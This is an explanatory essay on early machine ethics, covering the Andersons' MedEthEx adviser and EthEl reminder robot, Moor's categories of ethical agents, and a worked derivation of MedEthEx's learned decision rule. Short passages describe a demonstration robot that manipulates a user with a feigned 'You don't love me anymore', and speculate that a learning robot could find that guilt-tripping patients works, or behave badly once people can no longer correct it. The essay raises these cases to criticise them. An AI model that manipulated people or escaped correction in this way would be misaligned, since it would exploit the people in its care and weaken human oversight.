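# Eldercare Robots and Medical Advisers as the Showcase Systems of 2000s Machine Ethics

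## Machine ethics in the 2000s and the ideas behind its first systems

Machine ethics is research on making machines behave ethically, as opposed to the ethics of how people use machines. It took shape as a field between 2004 and 2006. Its best-known early systems came from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who specialises in applied ethics. With colleagues, they built MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a patient refuses treatment, and EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medication. Both apply a rule that a program derived from cases with agreed answers.

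### How the field began

In 2004 the Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen presented *Towards Machine Ethics* at a workshop on how groups of software programs organise themselves. The workshop had no session on ethics, so AAAI, the learned society for AI research that ran it, put the paper in one on adaptation. Mitchell Waldrop had already used the term "machine ethics" in a magazine article in 1987, although Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, credit it to J. Storrs Hall in 2000.

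A symposium on machine ethics followed in autumn 2005. In its abstract, AAAI distinguished the subject from computer ethics, the existing field that dealt with hacking, software property and privacy. Researchers on technology and ethics had mostly asked whether people use machines responsibly, and a few had asked how people ought to treat machines, but in both cases people did all the ethical reasoning. The organisers wanted machines to do some of it.

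Of the nineteen papers that AAAI (2005) lists for the symposium, one described a household robot that would run on utilitarian principles, another discussed the legal status of a "nonbiological machine", and several discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or the use of formal logic. Bill Hibbard, whose submission the organisers had turned down as a full paper, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that all but one of the papers on implementation used logic, and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and reward. His count is a little harsh, since Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had proposed to mine the web for statistics on what people find acceptable. But his complaint about reinforcement learning is relevant to much of what follows, because a machine that learns by reward keeps changing after its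 designers have finished with it.

In July 2006 the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics, which the Andersons edited. It included the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical machines and the fullest early account of the Andersons' method.

When the Andersons began their project, most people regarded ethical machines as science fiction, as Michael Anderson recalls in *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), an interview with the philosophers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos. The Andersons replied that quite simple machines already raise ethical questions. In *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection of essays they edited, they describe a demonstration video of a small mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her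 on why the medication matters. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video indicates that she knows. Later she has guests and sends the robot away, and it answers that she doesn't love it anymore. A machine with hardly any abilities has subjected a competent adult to paternalism, a false suggestion of affection, and possibly surveillance. The example establishes that a reminder robot can treat someone badly, but not whether the remedy is a robot that reasons about ethics or only a better-designed robot. Moor's classification helps to separate these two remedies.

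### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Moor sorts machines into four kinds by how ethics enters into their behaviour. The first kind, "ethical impact agents", includes any machine whose actions help or harm people, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. "Full ethical agents", the fourth kind, have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Machine ethics is mostly about the two kinds in between.

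An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the examples of cash machines that must pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn of a collision. A hospital infusion pump that will not deliver more than a set maximum dose would be another. Its engineers set the limit with harm to patients in mind, but the pump itself contains no representation of harm.

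An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to calculate what to do. A care robot would be one if it scored the harm of a missed dose and the intrusion of another reminder, then applied a principle for balancing them. EthEl was meant to be such a machine. In their summary of Moor's 2006 article, Anderson and Anderson repeat a comparison between explicit ethical agents and chess programs. The agent must represent the current situation, identify the actions open to it, and assess each by an ethical theory, much as a chess program represents the board, identifies the legal moves, and assesses them.

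Moor thought explicit agents were the right target for research because they are sophisticated enough to matter and "not so sophisticated that they might never exist". The Andersons agreed, but for a different reason. Susan Anderson holds that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify what it does by citing a principle they find reasonable, which the pump cannot do, however safe it is.

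The Andersons' care robot applies its principle in much the way the pump applies its ceiling, because the designers obtain the principle beforehand and write it into the program. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. He associates implicit agents with automatic responses to "fixed situations", and explicit ones with general principles that the agent fits to various kinds of situations. By that measure, a robot that handles one kind of dilemma is near the bottom of the explicit range. Moor called explicit ethical robots futuristic in both 2007 and 2009, whereas Anderson and Anderson announced in 2010 that they had programmed what was, to their knowledge, the first robot to act on an ethical principle. The two statements are compatible if Moor meant a machine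 that handles a wide variety of situations, which the Andersons' robot did not.

The classification has outlived the systems it was written for. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it against the European Union's AI Act.

### Duties that conflict

An explicit ethical agent needs a theory it can calculate with, and the Andersons first tried hedonistic act utilitarianism, the one that most resembles arithmetic. This theory, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure, counting everyone equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program named JEREMY that does this calculation. For each action, the user rates each person's pleasure from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results.

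Suppose a visitor arrives while a care-home resident is asleep. If the nurse wakes her, the visitor will very likely be very pleased (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and the resident somewhat displeased (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), for a total of 0.8. If the nurse lets her sleep, the resident will very likely be somewhat pleased (0.8) and the visitor somewhat displeased (−0.8), for a total of zero. JEREMY would recommend waking her. If she had asked that morning to be left alone, her request would affect the total only through her displeasure, which the visitor's pleasure would outweigh if it were great enough.

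Anderson and colleagues set four tests for an ethical theory: it should not contradict itself, it should cover every dilemma, people should be able to follow it, and its verdicts should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, utilitarianism can pass all but the last, where it faces the standard complaint that it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

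They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose book *The Right and the Good* (1930) denies that ethics comes down to a single principle. Ross listed seven prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is one that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. People should keep their promises, for instance, but someone who can prevent much harm by breaking a trivial promise should break it. The seven are:

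- fidelity, which covers promises and agreements;
- reparation for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude;
- justice;
- beneficence, or doing good;
- nonmaleficence, or not doing harm;
- self-improvement.

Ross thought the duty not to harm (nonmaleficence) was stronger than the duty to do good (beneficence), so he treated them as separate duties instead of adding them together as a utilitarian would.

Medicine had a shorter list of four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). The Andersons treat these as prima facie duties too. Three of them (beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice) are also on Ross's list. The fourth is respect for autonomy, which reflects medicine's move away from doctors deciding on patients' behalf. Under the definition Anderson and colleagues use, a patient's decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands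 the medical situation and the likely consequences of forgoing treatment. The decision must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

Neither list includes a rule for resolving conflicts between duties. If a patient refuses a tablet, for example, beneficence favours asking again and respect for autonomy favours leaving him alone, but the theory doesn't determine which duty should prevail. Ross advised people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always declare the convenient duty the weightiest. They add that without a decision procedure Ross's theory can fail all four tests.

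They seem to overstate the charge of inconsistency. Two prima facie duties can favour different actions without contradicting each other, because each supplies only a reason that another may outweigh. The charge of incompleteness is harder to answer, because a programmer has to specify how to weigh the duties, which a philosopher may be content to leave to judgement. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons call this gap the "decision principle problem" and explain that the chance of solving it with a computer was a major reason the philosopher on the team took up machine ethics.

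### Learning a rule from solved cases

The Andersons' solution borrows from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In his method, called reflective equilibrium, one starts from firm judgements about particular cases, looks for a principle that would explain them, tries it on further cases, and revises until the principle and judgements fit. The Andersons used a machine-learning program to search for the principle. Ethicists supply dilemmas whose answers they agree on, the program looks for a rule that yields those answers, and the team checks the rule against new cases.

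The Andersons' procedure is narrower than Rawls's. Rawls allowed people to revise a judgement about a case when it conflicted with a convincing principle. The Andersons' program treats the experts' verdicts as fixed and revises only the rule. It can therefore make expert opinion more orderly, but it cannot find the experts wrong, and it cannot learn from cases on which they disagree. The Andersons accept the second limit and hold that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists are divided.

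The program receives each solved case as a set of numbers. Every possible action has a duty score for each duty, a whole number from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The score combines an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected, an idea the team kept from JEREMY. The program must find the decision principle, the rule that compares two actions' duty scores to determine which action is ethically preferable.

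The technique is inductive logic programming, which learns if-then rules from positive examples, where the relation in question holds, and negative examples, where it doesn't. A rule is complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative one. Suppose the ethicists agree that a nurse should wake the sleeping resident when her blood sugar is dangerously low, but not when the hairdresser has come early. The rule "always wake her" is complete but not consistent, because it covers both cases. "Never wake her" covers neither, so it is consistent but not complete. "Wake her when that prevents serious harm" covers only the first case, so it is both complete and consistent.

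The rule "wake her when that prevents any harm at all" also fits both solved cases, and in general many rules will fit a small set of cases. The Andersons' program picks the least specific rule that fits, here the broader one, and keeps it until someone supplies a case that refutes it. If the ethicists add that a slightly stiff neck is no reason to wake her, the program has to narrow the rule. A learned principle therefore combines the experts' judgements with a guess about cases they have not been asked about.

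If-then rules suited the Andersons because a program can check them automatically for contradictions and people can read them. A machine that follows such a rule can also cite it as its reason, which was Susan Anderson's condition for trusting the machine. A simple alternative would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores, but Anderson and colleagues judged that weights could not express how the duties relate to one another. Marcello Guarini, a Canadian philosopher, trained neural networks on moral cases without stated principles.

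### What makes a system a showcase

A showcase system is a built example that a field uses to show what its problem is and what a solution looks like. It can do this well even if no patient ever uses it, whereas an ordinary application is judged by how well it works in use. A reminder device, for example, is good if patients keep it and take the right tablets at the right times.

MedEthEx and EthEl were intended as showcases. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson says the project's original purpose was to produce evidence for three claims, none of them about better care: that machines raise ethical concerns well before they are fully autonomous, that ethics is "representable and computable", and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does. He adds that the team "purposefully limited the scope" of its research to immediate, practical concerns, hoping to persuade doubters.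 Susan Anderson says in the same interview that they began with a type of medical dilemma "where the ethics is clear".

Fields often start with a tractable case, and that is reasonable. This one yielded a method that others could inspect and criticise. But a showcase also encourages people to generalise from it, as the Andersons did. Anderson and colleagues expected that law, business and journalism would each have their own set of duties, and that a decision principle for each could be abstracted in the same way. *Robot Be Good* goes from a robot that reminds one patient about one medication to an imagined day in the life of a robot that serves a whole care home, and says the second robot would need a more complicated principle but the same general approach. Features that made the small demonstration manageable could easily come to be seen as features of ethical machines in general.

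Three such features concern the machine itself more than its ethics. The systems assume that what the machine can do, and how well it can do it, stays fixed after the designers have settled its ethics. They also assume that the machine must choose from a closed list of actions written by the designers. Finally, they assume that a human supervises the machine. For MedEthEx, this is the health worker who decides whether to follow its advice, and for EthEl, it is the overseer, a doctor, nurse or other person who gives the care robot its settings and receives its alerts.

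## Why the field began with medicine and eldercare

Nothing in Ross's theory or Rawls's method points to medicine in particular. When the Andersons explained conflicting duties in Philosophy Now, their example was someone who has promised to clean out his parents' gutters and then gets a call from a friend whose car has broken down. For their working systems, though, they chose medicine and then eldercare. The reasons they gave for medicine between 2006 and 2009 fit together as an argument:

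1. Bioethicists discuss real cases and largely agree on the answers.
2. Medicine has an ethically defensible goal, the best possible health of the patient.
3. Medical ethics needs only a few duties.
4. A method that works in medicine can be carried over to other domains.
5. Therefore, machine ethics should begin with medicine.

The argument for starting with medicine depends most heavily on agreement among bioethicists, because the program could learn only from dilemmas with agreed answers. The Andersons thought bioethicists agreed partly because medicine has a defensible goal. A short list of duties kept the learning problem small, and a medical result was of wider interest because of the hope that the method could be used in other fields.

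Anderson and colleagues also had practical reasons for starting with medicine. The team's philosopher already worked on biomedical ethics. Health workers usually know enough to judge which duties a case involves and how strongly, so a program could ask them for this information instead of gathering it itself. As the baby boomers aged, hospitals would also face more end-of-life dilemmas.

### Do bioethicists agree?

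The Andersons attributed the agreement among bioethicists to the field's practical origins. Bioethics grew out of problems that doctors, insurers and hospital ethics boards had to resolve, they wrote in 2007, so its practitioners argued about actual cases while other ethicists made up artificial ones. This is plausible, since an ethics board has to reach some decision while the patient is still on the ward. But the Andersons did not measure the agreement. They wrote in the same article that they "made the assumption that there is a consensus among bioethicists" on the right answers.

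They drew those answers from ten pages of *Deciding for Others*, a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock (1989). Anderson and colleagues say they also relied on the project's own ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. When the team tested the learned rule on cases the program had not seen, it again compared the results with Buchanan and Brock's judgements. This was a fair test of whether the rule captured what Buchanan and Brock thought, but it could not establish that other bioethicists agreed with them.

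*Deciding for Others* is mainly about patients who cannot decide for themselves, whereas the Andersons' dilemma concerns a competent adult. Both subjects raise the question of who counts as competent, and Buchanan and Brock's answer was disputed. They proposed a sliding scale, on which a patient needs greater competence to make a riskier decision. Their critics included Beauchamp and Childress, whose four principles the Andersons were using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* also mentions debates over the correct definition of the concept. Bioethicists who define competence differently may still agree about most patients, so the dispute doesn't refute the Andersons' assumption, but it does suggest that they should have checked it.

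Better evidence about bioethics as a whole came much later, when Pierson and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States. Large majorities agreed on some questions. For example, 87% thought abortion ethically permissible. Schonfeld (2024), writing as president of the American bioethics society in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, pointed to the high levels of agreement. Respondents were more divided over medical aid in dying and payments to blood donors, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. Asked how to allocate scarce lifesaving resources, 48% favoured saving the most lives and 44% favoured giving everyone an equal chance.

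That last question is about justice, the only one of the four principles that the Andersons left out of their first system. In 2006 they planned to add it, and thought that bioethicists might not disagree about it. This looks optimistic given the survey. But none of these questions is the one the Andersons worked on, and a competent adult's refusal of treatment may well be one of the more settled matters in bioethics.

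The survey also found that bioethicists differ from the American public, for instance in being less willing to allow payments to organ donors. This difference matters because the people a care robot serves are not bioethicists. Ross had started from the moral intuitions of thoughtful, well-educated people, but the Andersons used the intuitions of experts instead. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects to this change and argues that designers should ask old people, their relatives and their carers which values matter to them. Some old people have come to believe they deserve very little, which makes their answers harder to rely on. Misselhorn proposes discussing such views with them in interviews and focus groups instead of letting experts decide. The objection is stronger against a robot that must decide how much to nag someone than against MedEthEx,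 because the experts consulted for MedEthEx themselves think a fully autonomous patient should have the last word.

The Andersons anticipated doubts about consensus. In Philosophy Now, they reply that most ethicists reject relativism, the view that no answer to an ethical dilemma is simply correct, and that people now agree about many things they once disputed, such as the wrongness of slavery. This shows that agreement is possible, but whether slavery is wrong is a very different question from whether to press a patient who has refused a tablet. The Andersons also suggest that scoring the features of a contested dilemma might resolve it, or at least reveal exactly where ethicists differ. This reply seems better because it gives the method a use even where ethicists disagree.

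They eventually measured agreement by testing GenEth, a later program that learns principles through a dialogue with ethicists. The ethicists agreed with its judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is evidence of agreement, but the test came long after the choice of medicine and did not compare medicine with other fields.

### The goal of health and the short list of duties

The Andersons argued that the goal of medicine is itself a good one, whereas in business the goal may be to make as much money as possible, and in law it may be to serve a guilty client. In such cases, ethics only limits how people pursue the goal.

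But in the dilemma that Anderson and colleagues chose, ethics limits the pursuit of health. A patient will probably die without an antibiotic but refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs. The researchers hold that the health worker should accept the refusal. Respect for autonomy limits the health worker much as a rule against fraud limits a merchant, so the contrast with business is weaker than it seems.

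In the refusal dilemma, the harm, benefit and autonomy at stake are all the patient's, so the program never has to weigh one person's interests against another's. This is a feature of the dilemma more than of medicine. Other medical dilemmas are much harder to score, such as that of a nurse with one free hour and two patients who need it.

People also differ in how much they value their health. Misselhorn asks how insistently a care system should intervene when an old person is not moving. Some people may welcome the interruption because they are afraid that something will happen to them, and others may resent it because they value their independence, but a rule learned from experts treats both the same way.

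Anderson and colleagues presented their short list of duties as a convenience, since four principles are easier to manage than Ross's seven duties. The refusal dilemma needs only three of the four, because it does not involve justice. Misselhorn considers these three too coarse for eldercare because they do not separate physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data a care system collects. The Andersons had allowed for revisions of this kind. If ethicists gave different answers to two cases with identical scores, the team would look for a missing duty or a finer scale. But each addition a real care robot needed would reduce the benefit of having started with a short list.

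### Carrying the method elsewhere

The reasons for choosing medicine are in tension with the hope of extending the method to other domains. If medicine is easier because its experts agree, its goal is good and its duties are few, then success there is weak evidence that the method would work in law or business, which the Andersons thought less favorable in these respects.

Anderson and Anderson later eased the tension by broadening their claim about consensus. In 2010, they expected most ethicists to agree on what is permissible in many of the settings where robots are likely to work. In their 2011 collection, they wrote that ethicists agree about many particular dilemmas, "hopefully in the areas where we would like autonomous machines to function". *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) applies the method to a car that can take control from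 its driver, and the consensus it relies on no longer depends on bioethics. They argued there that people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another.

A reminder robot avoids one common source of moral disagreement because it has no plausible rights or interests of its own to set against the patient's. But people will still disagree about how far a machine may watch or overrule someone, because the answer depends on what that person is owed.

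Agreed cases are also limited as a test of method because rival theories tend to agree on them too. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, defend a form of utilitarianism and report that it reaches the same verdict as the duty-based approach in the Andersons' own healthcare case. A designer therefore can't use success on that case to choose between the two theories for a domain where they would diverge.

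### Reminder robots and the eldercare meetings

The field's move from medicine in general to eldercare owed much to existing technology. Engineers were already building reminder systems because populations were ageing and carers were in short supply.

The Nursebot project was developing a mobile robot for elderly people with mild cognitive disorders. *Intelligent Monitoring in a Robotic Assistant for the Elderly* (Ramakrishnan and Pollack, 2000) describes how the robot would start with a detailed plan of the person's day, monitor whether she was carrying it out, and remind her when necessary about things such as her medication or favourite television programme. It could not monitor everything, because its sensors were limited, it might not follow her into the bathroom, and too much monitoring might annoy her. The system would therefore learn which activities to monitor and when to issue a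 reminder.

Ramakrishnan and Pollack treated annoyance as a practical constraint on monitoring. The Andersons thought it mattered morally, because a needless reminder fails to respect the patient's autonomy. In 2007 they complained that the best reminder systems considered the patient's situation to make reminders more efficient and natural, but ignored ethical duties.

Eldercare researchers did consider the risks, however. AAAI's 2002 workshop *Automation as Caregiver* included a paper on Pearl, the Nursebot project's robot, and another, "First, Cause No Harm", on making eldercare systems safe and trustworthy.

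Machine ethicists and eldercare engineers met in 2005, when AAAI ran a symposium called Caring Machines: AI in Eldercare alongside the one on machine ethics. The symposia shared one 45-minute session, in which the Andersons presented MedEthEx. The system advised on doctors' dilemmas with adult patients of any age, but the session gave it an early audience of eldercare engineers. Susan Anderson also moderated the eldercare symposium's panel on ethical issues, whose members included Sherry Turkle, a scholar of how people relate to machines.

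Three years later, Anderson and Anderson (2008) presented their eldercare system in *ETHEL* at AAAI's next symposium on the subject, in Arlington, Virginia. Of the papers AAAI lists, it was the only one whose title mentioned ethics. The others covered topics such as smart wheelchairs, detecting falls by sound, and a companion robot called the Huggable.

The idea of a reminder robot has lasted. Berlinger and colleagues (2026) describe ElliQ, a robot that looks like a desk lamp, tracks its user's medications, and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

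### The video at the 2008 symposium

A panel on machine ethics at the Arlington symposium showed the video that the Andersons later described in their 2011 collection. Michael Anderson described the panel that same weekend in a blog post, *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium on AI* (2008).

Anderson objected to the empty pill box, the lecture, the watching relative and the line "You don't love me anymore". He also objected to the robot's seemingly harmless promise to tell the woman when her favourite show and "the game" are on. He doubted that so simple a machine could act correctly if keeping a promise conflicted with a more important duty. Something close to this happens in the video, when the robot announces the show while she has guests and no longer wants to know.

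Anderson does not name the robot, but commercial products did offer remote viewing. ThinkAdvisor's *Senior alert* (2009) described CareBot, a companion robot from GeckoSystems, as allowing remote video and audio monitoring.

Anderson concluded that concern about the ethics of autonomous systems was "overdue", though some people considered it premature. The argument works as a reply to them, because one very simple machine that already raises ethical questions is enough to show that they were wrong.

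The reminder robot shows that ethical questions begin early, but it gives us little idea of what they will later become. The argument does not show that the ethical problems of advanced machines will be larger versions of the ones in the video. Every fault in the video is visible in a line or feature that somebody designed, and a designer who noticed the line about love could delete it. A robot that learns from experience which remarks get patients to take their tablets might discover that making people feel guilty works, and no designer would have written the line or know to look for it.

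The three duties used in the Andersons' systems also do not cover everything wrong in the video. The lecture is a clear conflict between health and autonomy. One could stretch autonomy to cover the surveillance, since the woman may not have agreed to it. But promise-keeping belongs to Ross's duty of fidelity, which is not a separate principle among the four medical ones. The remark about love is a kind of deception, and EthEl had no duty score for pretending to be hurt.

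### Reassuring a public raised on robot uprisings

The Andersons also had the wider public in mind. In 2007 they cited familiar stories such as the robot revolt in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the subjugation of humanity in *The Matrix*. They also cited the technologist Bill Joy, who had argued in 2000 that people should give up dangerous technologies, and offered machine ethics as a more realistic solution. They thought society might refuse to allow autonomous machines unless researchers could build in safeguards against unethical behaviour. *Robot Be Good* repeats the warning and adds that the future of AI could be at stake.

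That article opens with the nightmare of machines that harm or destroy us, then moves to an everyday question of manners in the dayroom of an assisted-living facility. Two residents want the television remote. The robot gives it to one of them and explains to the other that this is fair because she watched her favourite show the day before.

Researchers who hoped to reassure people had reason to choose a machine that is plainly helpful and has little power. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to stop unfounded fear from blocking useful devices, but it is less useful for finding out whether the fear is unfounded. HAL is frightening because it runs the ship and the crew struggle to switch it off. A robot that hands out the remote can show that machines can be considerate, but not how a machine would behave if the people around it could no longer correct it.

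Eldercare robots also raised concerns. Gunkel notes that Noel and Amanda Sharkey had warned of robots that infantilise or deceive old people, and that Robert and Linda Sparrow questioned the growing use of robots in eldercare more broadly.

Anderson and colleagues expected the public to more readily accept a machine that gives advice than one that acts on its own ethical judgement, because with an adviser people still make the decisions. This was one of their reasons for building the adviser MedEthEx before they gave an ethical principle to a robot.

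## MedEthEx, an adviser that chooses between two answers

MedEthEx advises on one dilemma: what a health worker should do when a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment. Its only two possible answers are to try again to change the patient's mind or to accept his decision as final. Treating the patient against his will is not an option, and the health worker is free to ignore the advice.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) present MedEthEx as a first step towards machines that treat people in need of health care with some ethical sensitivity. An adviser was easier to build than a machine that acts, because they could restrict it to a select group of users and a finite number of circumstances, and it could leave the decision to its user when ethicists disagree about a dilemma.

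### Three parts and three duties

MedEthEx consists of a training module, a question interface and an adviser. An ethicist uses the training module to describe a case, score both actions and enter the right one. The module stores the case and revises the decision principle to fit it. Health workers use the question interface instead of scoring the actions themselves. It is a kind of flow chart, based on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma, in which each answer leads to another question or to a duty score. The adviser then applies the decision principle to the scores and shows the user the preferable action, with a justification.

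The scores cover three duties:

| Duty | Score for trying again | Score for accepting the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | 0, +1 or +2, if the treatment would prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm | 0, −1 or −2 for the same harm |
| Beneficence | 0, +1 or +2, if the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life not at all, somewhat or significantly | 0, −1 or −2 for the same improvement |
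| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous, +1 if it is not |

The harm scores for the two actions mirror each other, and so do the benefit scores. Three facts therefore define a case: how much harm the treatment would prevent, how much good it would do, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases.

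This scale already includes debatable ethical judgments. It gives trying again full credit for the harm the treatment would prevent, as if a second conversation were sure to succeed. A patient who is terrified of needles may well refuse again. If he does, the health worker will enter the same answers and get the same advice, because no score records how many times she has already asked him.

The scale also treats asking the patient again as a mild violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, define a violation more narrowly, as interference with something a person has coherent reasons to do. Their typical examples are coercion, bodily injury and the suppression of someone's rational faculties, so a second polite conversation would not normally count. The Andersons' score is closer to how a patient might feel about being asked again, but the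 team chose it before any learning began.

### How the program learns the rule

To test whether one action is preferable to another, the program subtracts the second action's score on each duty from the first action's score. The three differences are ΔN for nonmaleficence, ΔB for beneficence and ΔA for autonomy. A positive difference favours the first action.

The decision principle consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each difference. An action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. Every solved case supplies two examples. If trying again is right, "try again is preferable to accept" is a positive example, and the reverse is a negative one.

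*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how a later version of the program searches for a rule. Every minimum starts at the lowest possible value, here −4, so the rule covers everything and makes each action preferable to the other. The program then raises the minimums until the rule covers no negative example. If this leaves a positive example uncovered, the program adds another clause to cover it. The steps below apply this procedure to the first two training cases from the conference paper.

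In Training Case 1, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear, and he will probably die without it. The health worker should try again. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting scores −2, −2 and +1. The differences in favour of trying again are therefore 4, 4 and −2, and those for the reversed pair are −4, −4 and 2. Raising one minimum by a single step is enough to exclude the reversed pair:

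- ΔN ≥ −3

Under this rule, almost any action is preferable to its alternative, unless it does as badly as possible on preventing harm. Raising the minimum for beneficence instead would have worked equally well, because one case isn't enough to tell which of the two duties mattered.

Training Case 2 is the religious refusal, in which the patient's long-standing beliefs forbid medication. The danger is the same, but his decision is fully autonomous, so the health worker should accept it. The differences in favour of accepting are −4, −4 and 3. The existing rule gets this case wrong in both directions, because it excludes accepting and covers trying again. The program has to add a minimum for autonomy to the first clause and create a second clause:

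- ΔN ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −2
- or ΔA ≥ 3

Only accepting a fully autonomous refusal produces an autonomy difference of 3, so such a refusal now prevails whatever the stakes.

The rule can be tested on a milder version of the religious refusal that the Andersons describe in Philosophy Now, in which the antibiotic would prevent complications that are unlikely to be severe. The differences in favour of accepting the refusal are −2, −2 and 3, which satisfy the new clause. Trying again has an autonomy difference of −3 and satisfies neither clause. Under the rule, accepting is therefore preferable, and the Andersons say medical ethicists would also recommend it.

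After two cases the rule still fails elsewhere. If a refusal is not fully autonomous and the harm at stake is less than severe, each action comes out as preferable to the other. The three remaining training cases are all of this kind:

- **The rumour.** A patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. The health worker should accept, since the good at stake is too small to justify pressing him. The differences in favour of accepting are 0, −2 and 2.
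- **The cancer.** A patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is free of it. He refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. The health worker should try again. The differences in favour of trying again are 2, 2 and −2.
- **The facial growth.** A patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large benign growth from his face. It has damaged his career and social life, but he is resigned to being an outcast, and his doctor believes that depression lies behind the refusal. The doctor should try again. The differences in favour of trying again are 0, 4 and −2.

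The final rule has four clauses. Leaving out every minimum of −4, which excludes nothing, they are:

| Clause | In symbols | In words, for this dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | ΔA ≥ 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal. |
| Low stakes | ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1 | Accept a less than fully autonomous refusal if no harm and at most some benefit is at stake. |
| Harm | ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake. |
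| Benefit | ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a significant benefit is at stake. |

The team summarizes this by saying that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

Each of these minimums is one step above a wrong answer that the clause must exclude. The harm clause, for example, requires a ΔN of at least 1 because trying again in the rumour case is wrong and has a ΔN of 0. It requires a ΔA of at least −2 because pressing the patient in the religious refusal is also wrong and has a ΔA of −3. If the ethicists had judged the rumour case differently, the rule would have been different.

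The conference paper describes five training cases, whereas the journal article of the same year and the Andersons' 2007 and 2009 accounts mention four. The journal article omits the case of irrational fear, but this does not affect the rule, because its four clauses handle that case correctly even when it is not used in training.

### The eighteen cases

The next table applies the four clauses to all 18 cases. It is the author's own calculation, not one the Andersons published. In one case, the treatment would prevent some harm but bring no benefit, and the refusal is not fully autonomous. Trying again has differences of 2, 0 and −2, which satisfy the harm clause. Accepting the refusal has differences of −2, 0 and 2, which satisfy no clause, so the answer is to try again. The other cases work the same way.

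| Harm the treatment would prevent | Improvement in quality of life | Refusal fully autonomous | Refusal not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept | Accept |
| None | Some | Accept | Accept (the rumour) |
| None | Significant | Accept | Try again (the facial growth) |
| Some | None | Accept | Try again |
| Some | Some | Accept (the milder religious refusal) | Try again (the cancer) |
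| Some | Significant | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | None | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | Some | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | Significant | Accept (the religious refusal) | Try again (the irrational fear) |

The rule gives 11 answers of "accept" and 7 of "try again", and never supports both actions in the same case. The two cases in the top row are hardly dilemmas, because a health worker would have no reason to recommend a treatment that neither prevents harm nor does good.

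The Andersons emphasise that the program needed only four solved cases to get the other 14 right, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because 12 of the 14 follow from the four by common sense. If the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, she should also accept one when less is at stake. This inference, which Anderson and colleagues themselves call commonsense, settles eight cases. If she should accept the refusal in the rumour case, she should also accept it when the drug would do no good at all. If she should try again in the cancer case, she should also try again in the three cases where the refusal is equally doubtful and the stakes are higher.

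In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm without improving the patient's quality of life. No training case settles them, because the patient with cancer also stood to lose some benefit. The program nevertheless treats harm alone as a sufficient reason to try again. Anderson and colleagues explain that their implementation is biased toward clauses that constrain as few duties as possible, so it dropped benefit from the harm clause. They report that ethicists agree with the results.

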